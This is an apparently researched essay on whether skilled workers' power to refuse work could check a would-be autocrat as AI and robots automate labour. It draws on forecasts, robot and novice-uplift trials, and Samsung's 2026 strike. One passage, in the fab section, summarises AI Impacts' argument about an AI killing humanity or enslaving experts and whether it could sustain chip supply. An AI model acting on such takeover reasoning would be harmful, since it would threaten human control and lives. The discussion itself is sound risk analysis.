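
### The order that the forecasts imply

| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
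| Lifland and colleagues | Replace human AI researchers | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Cotra, as reported by Redwood Research | Reach parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Redwood Research | Reach parity in AI research | Median early 2031 |
| Cotra, as reported by Redwood Research | Reach parity in AI production | Median mid 2032 |
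| Redwood Research | Reach parity in AI production and in winning wars | Median late 2034 |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Become self-sufficient | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Erdil, as reported by Patel | Automate everything | Median 2040 |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Become self-sufficient | Median about 2076 |

The forecasters expect AI research to be automated first and physical production last, and they disagree far more about the end of the process than about the beginning. Cotra made her estimates before METR's assessment, which she thinks points to much shorter timelines. The forecasts are also not fully independent. Cotra thanks Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo for comments on her November post, and Redwood uses her definition of parity. Lee's agreement that physical work will last longest is stronger evidence, because Lee shares few of the others' expectations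 about speed.

Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress in software. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within weeks a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative. Lifland and colleagues later inferred a speed-up from METR's assessment that even their most aggressive model had put at under 4% likely less than three months before the assessment. Lee's hopes for delivery robots, by contrast, were too optimistic. One magazine article is weak evidence about robotics forecasts, but if both kinds of error continue, the interval between automated research and automated production will be longer than Cotra's dates suggest, and physical workers will keep their leverage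 for longer.

### Surveys and rankings of occupations

Experts' answers to surveys about AI depend heavily on wording, which limits the surveys' value as a broader check on a handful of forecasters who know one another. In a 2023 survey of AI academics led by Katja Grace, the median date for AI that could replace human labour was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The earlier date came from a question about machines doing every task, and the later one from a question about automating every occupation. The answers also shifted when respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year rather than the year that matched a given probability. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the advances that led forecasters to revise their dates in 2026.

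Rankings of occupations usually compare a job's tasks with what AI can do, but a high score on the tasks may not mean that employers can replace the worker. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Such a result is even weaker evidence that a machine could restore power if a line crew walked out.

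The forecasts in the table don't rank electricians, chip technicians and lorry drivers against each other, because they give a single parity date for AI production, which includes all three jobs.

*A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that certain occupations would resist automation even if AI outperformed people at all cognitive and physical work (TAI stands for transformative AI). Like Borretti's personal chefs, people in these jobs could not block a power seizure by refusing to work, since a machine could do it instead.

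### What a ruler would ask instead

Forecasters usually ask when AI could do a job, or when it would be cheaper than a person. A would-be autocrat would want to know when he could dismiss people he did not trust and still keep control. He might reach that point long before a company found it profitable to replace its workers with AI, or well afterwards if he trusted his relatives more than the AI.

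Mowshowitz lists six things people mean by AI "timelines", from the arrival of a particular capability to the death of every human. They include the moment when AI systems are visibly in charge, but not the moment when a single person no longer needs anyone else's consent.

The dates also don't account for the disruption a seizure of power would cause. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, and Redwood mostly leaves out aggressive policies to slow it. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready, but she is describing companies in normal competition. After a seizure of power, foreign suppliers might stop deliveries and skilled workers might flee, and either would slow robot production.

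Refusal barely comes up in the debate between Cotra and Lee. Lee raises it when he imagines an AI running a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he doesn't think people would put up with it.

Forecasts cover enforcers even less. Redwood's late-2034 milestone includes winning wars, but a ruler also needs enforcers to search flats, guard prisoners and stand in front of a crowd for weeks. An army of machines that could defeat a foreign opponent might still do those jobs badly.

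## Controlled tests: robots, and novices guided by AI

A skilled worker can lose their veto if a robot can do the job, or if an unskilled person can do it by following an AI's instructions. Researchers have tested both, mostly on household chores, tabletop tasks and laboratory work, so applying their results to a power station or a chip factory takes some guesswork.

### Why repair is hard for a robot

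Suppose a technician has to replace a leaking valve behind a row of pipes. She can't see the last bolt, so she finds it with her fingertips, feels the thread catch, and stops tightening before the metal gives way. If the new valve leaks too, she has to work out why, perhaps on a machine she has never opened. To do the same job, a robot would need a sense of touch, control over how hard it pushes, a body that fits into the space, and a way to diagnose faults that weren't in its training.

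*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes failures in all these areas. A research team let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, control eight real robots without first showing it how to do the tasks. It handled rigid objects reliably but never managed to insert a plug. Two of the three attempts on one arm ended in a collision fault that the model could not clear. The model had no direct measure of the load its commands put on the motors, and the finger joints of one robot hand stalled and reached 62°C during repeated attempts at a grasp.

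The team also tried the model in a simulated flat. In a narrow kitchen, the robot held the fridge door open with one arm, but the door blocked its other arm. When it let go to reach inside, the door swung shut. It had planned for its gripper and the handle but not for the rest of its body, a weakness that would matter a lot when working behind a row of pipes. At an unfamiliar tap, it kept pushing the handle instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed.

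GPT-6 Astra also often failed to detect whether it had succeeded. In another simulation, it classified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle appeared to overlap with the peg, but the mug ended up on the table. A technician who wrongly believes a part is in place can do more harm than one who leaves the fault alone.

Extra time helps in simulation, where the world pauses while the model reasons. On the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, allowing ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled the success rate. In the physical world, motors overheat and machinery keeps running while the model reasons. On a humanoid robot, the model spent about 90% of each run reasoning, and a single attempt to handle an object took over an hour.

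### Results by late 2026

Those findings date from October 2026 and quickly became outdated. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the robotics company XDOF tested it on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot. It succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. It tied a knot in a rope and opened out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects models to master all 16 tasks soon.

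Robots have also started to improve at precision work, which matters most for repair. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. It found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds within three months. Those odds compare systems with one another, so a system can lead by a wide margin and still fail most of the time. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model fully finished one in ten, and each finished task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing.

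Playground, which sells evaluations to robot developers, projects that the best system would finish about nine in ten of those tasks within a year if the pace since September holds. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection is based on only three months of progress. A ruler planning for a strike would care much more about which projection was right than about the $115.

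Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robot had never entered. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room, make a bed, or fold a towel and drop it in a basket, with no credit for partial success. Helix had learned these chores from data gathered elsewhere, so the test covered new rooms and objects rather than new chores. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), Figure ran the evaluation blind. An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human activity succeeded only 9% of the time.

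*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Nearly every model failed to load a dishwasher, and only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 attempts. No model ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

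| Test | AI model | Task | Full successes | Practice and human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, real robots | GPT-6 Astra | Pick up and place rigid objects | 17 of 18 | Written guidance beforehand; a person held an emergency stop |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | Fold cloth, on one robot | 2 of 4 | Same |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | Insert a plug | 0 of 11 | Same |
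| Same | GPT-6 Astra | Navigate and search, on one robot | 9 of 23 | Same |
| Ember-0, real robot, in 量子位 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 two-armed tasks | 41.2% of 480 | People labelled errors and collisions |
| Figure's 30 homes, in 爱范儿 | Helix 2.5 | Tidy toys, make beds, fold towels | 237 of 420 | Any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure |
| Artificial Analysis, simulation | GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten household and light industrial tasks in new rooms | 61 of 100 | Five practice runs per task |

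A ruler could not count on repeated attempts to make up for a robot's low success rate. A robot that succeeded 41% of the time would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only if failures were independent and did no damage. Failures bunch together in particular tasks, as they did with the dishes and the laundry, and a robot that lacks the skill gains little from another attempt. In repair work, a failed attempt may also break the part.

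GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did far worse on Robots' Last Exam, a test built around paid work. Its first ten settings are real workplaces, with jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, and both models scored zero on manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

### The argument over touch

Some roboticists think a better model won't be enough, because robots cannot feel what they are doing. Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for this in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. He founded a company that sold thousands of humanoid robots to factories and now builds wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has long experience with the problem and a commercial interest in the answer.

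Brooks was responding to companies such as Figure and Tesla, which hoped that robots would learn dexterity from videos of human hands, much as language models learned from text. He pointed out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people already had good ways of capturing them. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else, so a video of a person folding a shirt leaves out much of what guides the fingers.

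Brooks uses an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much the fingers depend on touch. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After her fingertips were anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

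The woman did eventually light the match, however. A company might reject a robot that took four times as long as a person, but a ruler trying to restore electricity might be glad to have it. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, though, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

One reply to Brooks is that other sensors can stand in for skin. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate between Cotra and Lee, compared robot hands to self-driving cars. A car's cameras can't do everything an eye does, but the car can also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand might similarly combine a pressure sensor with infrared. In Figure's *Scaling Helix*, engineers gave an earlier robot a basic sense of touch by feeding force measurements to its controller. Its successor, in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, also has touch sensors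 in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. These additions give Figure's robots a better sense of touch than the ones Brooks criticised, but they also suggest that he was right that video isn't enough.

The other reply is that better software can get more out of poor robot hands, which is close to Cotra's view that today's robots are limited more by their software than their hardware. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was very good. Painting needs little force, so two results from the October study bear more directly on repair. On one pair of robot hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three grasps by itself but succeeded at all three once people had written basic grasping routines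 for it. Since the hands were the same, the software had been the limit. On a two-armed robot, the model could not see whether a flower stem was going into a vase, so it moved its free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening. A single-armed robot had failed the same task.

Lee suggested a third way round the problem: redesign equipment with bigger knobs so that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs. A ruler could do that in a new plant, but it would be slow and expensive in the ageing power stations he would inherit.

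Robots' rapid progress since September 2026 in handling cloth and doing precision work counts against the strong version of Brooks's argument, because they have far less sense of touch than a person. His argument holds up best inside cramped machines, where a good deal of repair work happens and a robot has to feel its way because no camera can get a view.

### People as the hands of an AI

A ruler who could not get robots with good enough hands could use AI-directed human labour instead. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes manual workers carrying phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, through which an AI watches what each person does, gives specific advice in real time, and coordinates large numbers of people on complicated projects. This needs better AI but not better robots, so Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories.

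Forethought estimates that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors:

- Better workers: about 2 times. Studies within firms suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and AI advice could bring the others up to that level.
- Better organisation: about 3 times. The top firms are roughly three times as productive as the average firm, and AI could plan and manage as well as they do.
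- More workers: about 2 times. People whose office jobs AI had taken over would move into manual work.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10 in what it calls a rough research note. The factors probably overlap, because the top firms may owe part of their lead to better workers. Those firms may also have better machines, which advice can't supply.

Even so, the estimate shows two ways automation could weaken a strike. The first two factors, which exclude the extra workers, multiply to six. If they applied to essential services and the remaining workers could cover every kind of job, a ruler could lose five out of six manual workers and still match the old output. The third factor, the extra workers, would supply strike-breakers, since many redundant office staff would need the money.

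None of Forethought's three factors measures how well a complete beginner could do an expert's job. Raising an average electrician to the level of the best is easier than getting an accountant to do an electrician's work.

Cotra and Lee discussed unskilled people with cameras and earpieces, who are closer to that case. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of them, not the thousand Cotra suggested. A ruler could house a thousand people on one site, but tens of millions would be spread across the country, many of them far from any guard.

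The cameras would also help the ruler control his workers. An AI that tracked a technician's hands and compared the time taken for each step with the expected time would detect slow or careless work that a guard might miss.

### Trials with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do skilled work with their hands. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants worked alone, with no training except in safety and in using AI, and had to choose their own materials and find out how the equipment worked.

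The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three biology tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

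Other measures look better for AI. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

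Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users grew less confident over the weeks that AI was helping them. In one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials.

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The participants in the laboratory evidently lacked some manual and visual skills that a chatbot couldn't supply.

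However, the laboratory trial tested only a weak version of AI-directed labour. Its participants typed questions and uploaded photographs on a laptop, and no AI watched them work or interrupted when they were about to make a mistake. The models they used were more than a year old by the end of 2026. A ruler could give his novices a newer model, a live camera and perhaps one loyal expert for every fifty people. But the undergraduates in the trial had volunteered and presumably wanted to succeed, and a ruler could not count on conscripts to want the same.

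### What guided novices would do to a veto

If guided novices could do skilled work adequately, a ruler could replace skilled workers in the days or weeks it takes to gather and equip people, rather than the years it takes to train an expert. Skilled trades would then lose their power to block him by refusing to work, even before robots could do their jobs. He would still need people, willing or coerced, but only a refusal by a large share of the unskilled population could stop him, and such a group would be as hard to organise as Borretti's peasants.

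A ruler might not need most of his novices to succeed. At the AI group's success rate, about 1,900 recruits would yield 100 people who could complete the core tasks within eight weeks. At the internet group's rate, about 1,500 would be enough, without any AI. Trying out large numbers of people can therefore substitute for training, provided that the other 95% don't wreck the equipment while they learn. That risk is reasonable with cheap laboratory supplies but far too high with a high-voltage transformer. Completing a task once is also a much lower standard than doing it every day.

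Eight weeks is still too long for a system that fails within hours. A ruler facing a walkout by grid operators would need novices who could do the work almost at once, or novices he had prepared in secret. He would need AI-directed labour most during a blackout, but a blackout can take down the phone network that carries the AI's instructions. He could run a smaller model on local machines with their own generators, if he had set them up beforehand.

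### Wear, rare faults and scale

Most of the robot trials lasted minutes or hours, and even the novices worked for only eight weeks. A robot can pass a short test and still wear out within days. One of the October study's robots tried twice to collect flowers, and both times its torso overheated and it had to stop. Lee points out that the human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Evidence on how often working robots break down, and who repairs them, has to come from warehouses and mines rather than laboratories.

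Short tests are also likely to miss rare faults. Suppose one job in a thousand involves a fault the robot cannot handle. A test with 30 trials would have a 3% chance of including such a job, and all 480 trials of Ember-0 together would have a 38% chance. A power company that does 10,000 repairs a year would meet the fault about ten times.

XDOF ran its trials on six workstations, whereas a national grid would need thousands of robots or guided novices, and that scale brings a further risk. Technicians differ in training and experience, so when one is stuck, another may know the answer. If a hundred robots run the same model, or a hundred novices take instructions from one AI, and one of them can't fix a fault, the others probably can't either. Once somebody has solved the problem, though, the solution can go to every robot and novice at once, so a ruler who started early could work through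 many rare faults before he had to rely on machines.

Until then, he would probably use robots and novices for routine work and keep a few experts for everything else. Those experts would retain what was left of their trade's veto. Their buffer time would now depend on how soon the system developed a fault that nobody else could fix, rather than on how long it could run without staff. Neither they nor the ruler could know whether they would have to hold out for a day or a year.

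## Working chip factories: who keeps them running

Machines already do the routine jobs in a modern fab, and people deal with whatever goes wrong. A ruler with unreliable robots would divide the work in much the same way.

### Who does what

Chips start as wafers, thin discs of silicon that go through hundreds of steps. An automated transport system carries the wafers between machines in sealed pods of about 24, so hardly anyone moves a wafer by hand. Process engineers choose the settings for each step, such as temperature and timing, and work out why a batch has defects. Equipment technicians clean the machines, adjust them and replace worn parts on a schedule. This preventive maintenance still depends heavily on people, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026). Other staff look after ventilation, drainage and fire protection.

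Some of the people a fab needs work for other companies. Toolmakers send service engineers to repair machines that are too delicate to ship out. The most important toolmaker is ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If ASML's engineers stopped coming, a fab could not find another firm that knew the machines as well. Other suppliers deliver gases, chemicals and spare parts, many of which a fab can stockpile.

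Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, has about 78,000 people in its chip division, including designers and office staff. When a strike threatened in May 2026, the company estimated how many of them it needed at work each day to keep its sites safe and its wafers from spoiling. Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026) lists 2,396 people for safety and 4,691 to protect equipment and products, a total of 7,087, or about 9% of the division. Samsung had a reason to estimate high, because everyone on that list would have to work through the strike.

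A ruler who wanted only to maintain idle fabs might therefore need fewer than one chip employee in ten. Making chips takes more people, but a headcount doesn't show how much of the work machines already do, since one technician may look after many machines. The drop in output when people leave is more informative, and Samsung's workers provided a rough measurement of it in April 2026.

### A night shift with too few people

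On 23 April, thousands of Samsung workers were in a dispute over bonuses. Many of them attended a rally at the company's Pyeongtaek site, south of Seoul, and then skipped the 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift. The union said that during the shift, memory output at Samsung's Korean plants fell by 18% and foundry output, which is chips made to other companies' designs, fell by 58% (Jin, 2026, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*, Reuters). Samsung declined to comment.

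The figures refer to wafers moved during the shift, not finished chips, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. At those rates, the memory lines lost the equivalent of about an hour and a half of an eight-hour shift, and the foundry lines lost a little over four and a half hours. Most of that work was probably delayed rather than lost. Wafers can spoil if they wait too long between steps, but nobody reported that many did.

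Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* attributes the gap to what the lines make. A memory line makes a few standard products in huge numbers and needs little help from staff once it is stable. A foundry line makes dozens or even hundreds of designs at once, and skilled staff have to step in at various points. The foundry figure is more relevant to a would-be autocrat who wants AI processors, because foundries make them.

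However, automation may not explain the whole gap. Output fell by 3% to 33% on individual memory lines and by 43% to 74% on foundry lines. Without knowing how many people stayed away from each line, it is impossible to separate the effect of automation from the effect of attendance. One night's output is also weak evidence of what would have happened in a second week. By then, managers might have learned to cover for absent workers, or machines might have stopped working one after another because they had missed their maintenance.

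### The strike that Samsung bought off

Demand for AI chips had sharply raised Samsung's profits, and its staff wanted a share. According to the union, workers at SK hynix, a smaller Korean rival, had received bonuses more than three times as large the year before (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). The union asked Samsung to pay chip workers 15% of operating profit as bonuses and to stop capping bonuses at half of annual salary. On 13 May the union rejected a compromise and announced an 18-day strike starting on 21 May.

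Samsung began to slow its lines before any workers had walked out. Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside* describes staff taking about 360,000 wafers off the automated transport system at Pyeongtaek so that a halt would not trap the wafers there. Financial News reported that the company also cut the supply of new wafers to some lines by about 30%. The threat of a strike therefore reduced production, although the preparations would also have limited the damage from a strike.

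Nobody knew how much a strike would cost. Fortune (2026) cites industry estimates of 30 to 100 trillion won ($20 to $67 billion) if the fabs shut down completely, which Samsung thought possible. Asia Business Daily reports projections that losses would reach 10 to 20 trillion won even with essential staff at work, and that production would take at least a month to recover. Analysts quoted by TrendForce thought the strike might disrupt only 3–4% of DRAM, the working memory in computers, and 2–3% of NAND, which stores files. Business leaders were pressing the government to step in, which is a reason to be wary of the highest figures.

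On 18 May the Suwon District Court ordered the unions to maintain usual staffing for safety work and wafer protection during any strike, or pay 100 million won (about $67,000) a day. The court did not specify how many people that meant, though Samsung had asked for about 7,000, its weekday figure. Kim (2026) reports in *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling* that the union said the order did not hinder the strike at all, pointing out that the court's definition of "usual" included weekends and holidays, when fewer people work. Lawyers disagreed about who was right. One told Financial News, in *"Maintain Normal Staffing," Court Rules, but Union Vows to Push Ahead* (2026), that the order effectively banned the strike, given how chip making works.

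The government also had a stronger, rarely used power called emergency arbitration, which would have let the labour minister stop all industrial action immediately and ban it for 30 days. A would-be autocrat who inherited South Korea's laws could use it to shorten a chip strike considerably without arresting anyone.

Neither the order nor the power was tested, because the labour minister mediated a deal hours before the strike was due to begin. The union called off the walkout, which nearly 48,000 members had planned to join. Reuters' *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026) gives the terms. Samsung dropped the cap and agreed to set aside about 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for special bonuses. It will pay the bonuses in company stock for at least ten years, provided the division earns more than 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and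 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. Wages also rose by an average of 6.2%. Nearly 74% of the 62,616 members who voted approved the deal, according to Jin and Kim's *Samsung's unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal* (2026). April's night shift therefore remains the only stoppage with a measured loss of output.

The Investor, a Korean business news site, gives the expected bonuses for 2026:

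| Staff | Average bonus per person |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 567.1 million won (about $367,000) |
| Foundry and chip design | 161.5 million won (about $104,000) |
| Phones, televisions and appliances | 6 million won (about $4,000) |

Output had fallen three times as far on the foundry lines as on the memory lines, yet foundry staff got less than a third as much. Memory was making very large profits while the foundry was losing money, so Samsung had much more to lose from a stoppage in memory. That fits Marshall's reasoning about plasterers, whose pay could rise only as far as the value of the house allowed. A ruler who was short of AI processors might value the foundry staff more.

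The deal also split the workforce. The union had grown to more than 76,000 members by the end of April and had won legal recognition as the majority union. By June it had 58,270 members, less than half of Samsung's 128,881 employees, because staff outside the chip division were leaving in protest. One rival union grew from around 2,600 members to 20,923. It asked a court to suspend the agreement and lost (권, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*, 2026). In August the largest union said it would negotiate separately in 2027 (Lee Gyu-lee, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*, 2026). By November some employees were forming a sixth union (The Korea Herald, *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts*, 2026).

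The way these workers organise has changed much faster than their jobs. Only about 5,000 people, or 15% of the union's members, joined a strike at Samsung in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily. Two years later nearly ten times as many were ready to stop work, but the alliance behind them began to break up within weeks of winning. A ruler could try to divide workers on purpose, as Samsung did by accident, by paying the group he needed most and letting the others resent it. But the Samsung workers wanted money, which the company had, so the dispute offers little evidence on whether they would refuse to serve a ruler they wanted to remove.

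### Skill that nobody has written down

Samsung had little choice but to bargain, because it could not have hired another 48,000 people who knew its machines. In the Asterisk debate, Timothy Lee imagines a more extreme case, in which everyone in the world's semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which workers gain through practice and nobody has written down. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

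AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the same idea to argue that an AI that killed every human would probably doom itself. Its processors would wear out, and replacing them would require one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the knowledge in that chain is "local and illegible", passed on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. Good robot hands would help, but even people with working hands have to learn each trade. To be confident of surviving, the AI would have to practise the whole process first, and people would probably notice.

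A human usurper has an easier task. He needs the experts to keep working while he looks for replacements, and once he holds power he can openly practise replacing them. In a post, AI Impacts considers an AI that enslaves or persuades the experts, but argues that it would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and they are scattered around the world. The same objection applies to a human ruler. A commenter on the post argues that AI Impacts overstates the obstacles because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side.

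Cotra replies to Lee that companies will train AI on the unwritten skills, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job would be profitable. Cotra also says AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Learning by trial and error is unusually hard in a fab because, as Kremer's O-ring theory describes, small failures at each step compound. If a wafer goes through 500 steps and each preserves 99.9% of the chips, about 61% survive to the end, but at 99% per step, fewer than 1% do. A new workforce that was only slightly worse at every step would make almost no working chips, and it might not discover an early mistake until it tested the finished wafer weeks later. But the machines would still hold many of their old settings, and an AI could compare readings from every machine in the building, which no technician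 can do.

Lee also questions whether automating the work would be as profitable as Cotra thinks. He expects machines already do most routine tasks in fabs, so replacing the remaining people would save their salaries without speeding up production much. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced AI processors, can supply. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects the hard part is moving the expertise. A new fab in the United States needs people who know how to fix the machines and will work the night shift, and there are few such people.

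Lee's "decades" is best read as an upper limit, because in a real strike some workers would return, others could train replacements, and the toolmakers would still exist. Most strikers could not go without pay for even a small fraction of that time.

### Fabs without people by 2030

Samsung has started to do what Cotra's first answer predicts. By June 2026, about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, had joined its new data-sharing platform, according to *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026). The platform gives them live data from the fabs and feeds the pooled data to an AI model. A supplier can use the platform to diagnose a faulty machine remotely, where it once had to send a technician. Fewer service engineers then need to enter the fab, but Samsung still depends on the supplier, which could stop providing remote help.

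Samsung is also trying to automate the technicians' work. In November, 이 (2026) reported in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* that its chip division had set up a robotics team to take over jobs that still need human hands. Wang expects preventive maintenance to be the first target. Edaily's *삼성 ‘무인 팹’ 밑그림 공개…이기종 로봇 통합* (2026) describes a plan to connect different kinds of robots in one system for inspection and upkeep. Samsung will show its first humanoid for precision manufacturing in January 2027, according to Kim Ahyoung (2026) in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*.

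Samsung's goal is older than the strike threat, although Saleem presents all this as a response to it. SemiMedia (2024) reported in January 2024 that Samsung wanted fully unmanned chip factories by 2030. The dispute may well have added urgency. In its own, more cautious announcement in March 2026, Samsung committed to turning all its factories into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030 and progressively introducing robots for running lines, moving materials and precision assembly, but it did not promise to remove the people (Samsung, 2026).

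The pay deal may weaken one motive for cutting jobs, because the bonus pool is a share of profit and would not automatically shrink with the workforce. In the first half of 2026 the chip division earned 142.9 trillion won, and 10.5% of that is about 15 trillion. If Samsung halved the workforce and kept the same rules, each remaining worker would collect twice as much. Samsung would still gain a workforce less able to stop production, and it could demand different terms after 2035.

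Outsiders can't easily judge whether robots will be able to do the maintenance by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with plugs suggests that work on delicate machines would be difficult, but robots have improved since then, and a fab is more orderly than an unfamiliar kitchen. The same machines stand in the same positions every day, and Samsung can repeat a scheduled job thousands of times to train a robot. Unscheduled faults will probably need people for longer, which would leave a smaller group of technicians and service engineers with more influence over output than they have now.

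### Lorry drivers and unfinished fabs

A fab also has to be built before anyone can maintain it, and building it takes workers who have nothing to do with chips. In June 2026, a strike by a South Korean union of ready-mix concrete drivers disrupted major semiconductor building sites (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Work on new fabs for both Samsung and SK hynix reportedly stalled.

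The lorry drivers had leverage because concrete sets within hours, so a builder cannot stockpile it. But they would be far easier to replace than process engineers. A ruler could put army drivers in the lorries within days, and self-driving lorries may eventually need no driver. The drivers could delay a ruler's expansion by a few weeks, which would matter little in a project that takes years.

### What a ruler would lose

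The strike at Samsung hurt the company within one shift, because it sells chips and loses money whenever it makes fewer. Apple and HP were asking about deliveries before the strike began. A ruler would only use chips, and AI Impacts estimates that a processor lasts about five to seven years. If he were content with his existing machines, chip workers would have to stay on strike for most of that time before he ran short.

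Chip workers could block his growth much sooner. If he had seized power with too few machines to replace his soldiers and clerks, a chip strike might keep him dependent on them. Chip workers could not stop him by themselves in that case, but the strike would give soldiers and clerks longer to stop him by refusing to work.

A country that depends on chip exports is a partial exception. Samsung accounts for almost a quarter of South Korea's exports, and a central bank official told Reuters that the 18-day strike could take half a percentage point off growth that year. A ruler there would feel the loss of income long before any shortage of chips, and he might need that money to pay his enforcers. A loss of that size would hurt him but not bring him down, though a strike lasting months could be far more serious.

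No single ruler's police could reach most of the key staff. Each step in the chip supply chain has only a few important companies, as AI Impacts points out, and they are in different parts of the world. A usurper in the United States could take over leading AI companies and their data centres but would still rely on Taiwan for most advanced processors, South Korea for much of the memory and the Netherlands for ASML's machines. A usurper in Taiwan or South Korea would have fabs and trained staff within his borders but would still need ASML.

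Distance protects these workers from arrest, but companies and governments would usually decide whether to supply the new regime. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China without a strike by the company's engineers.

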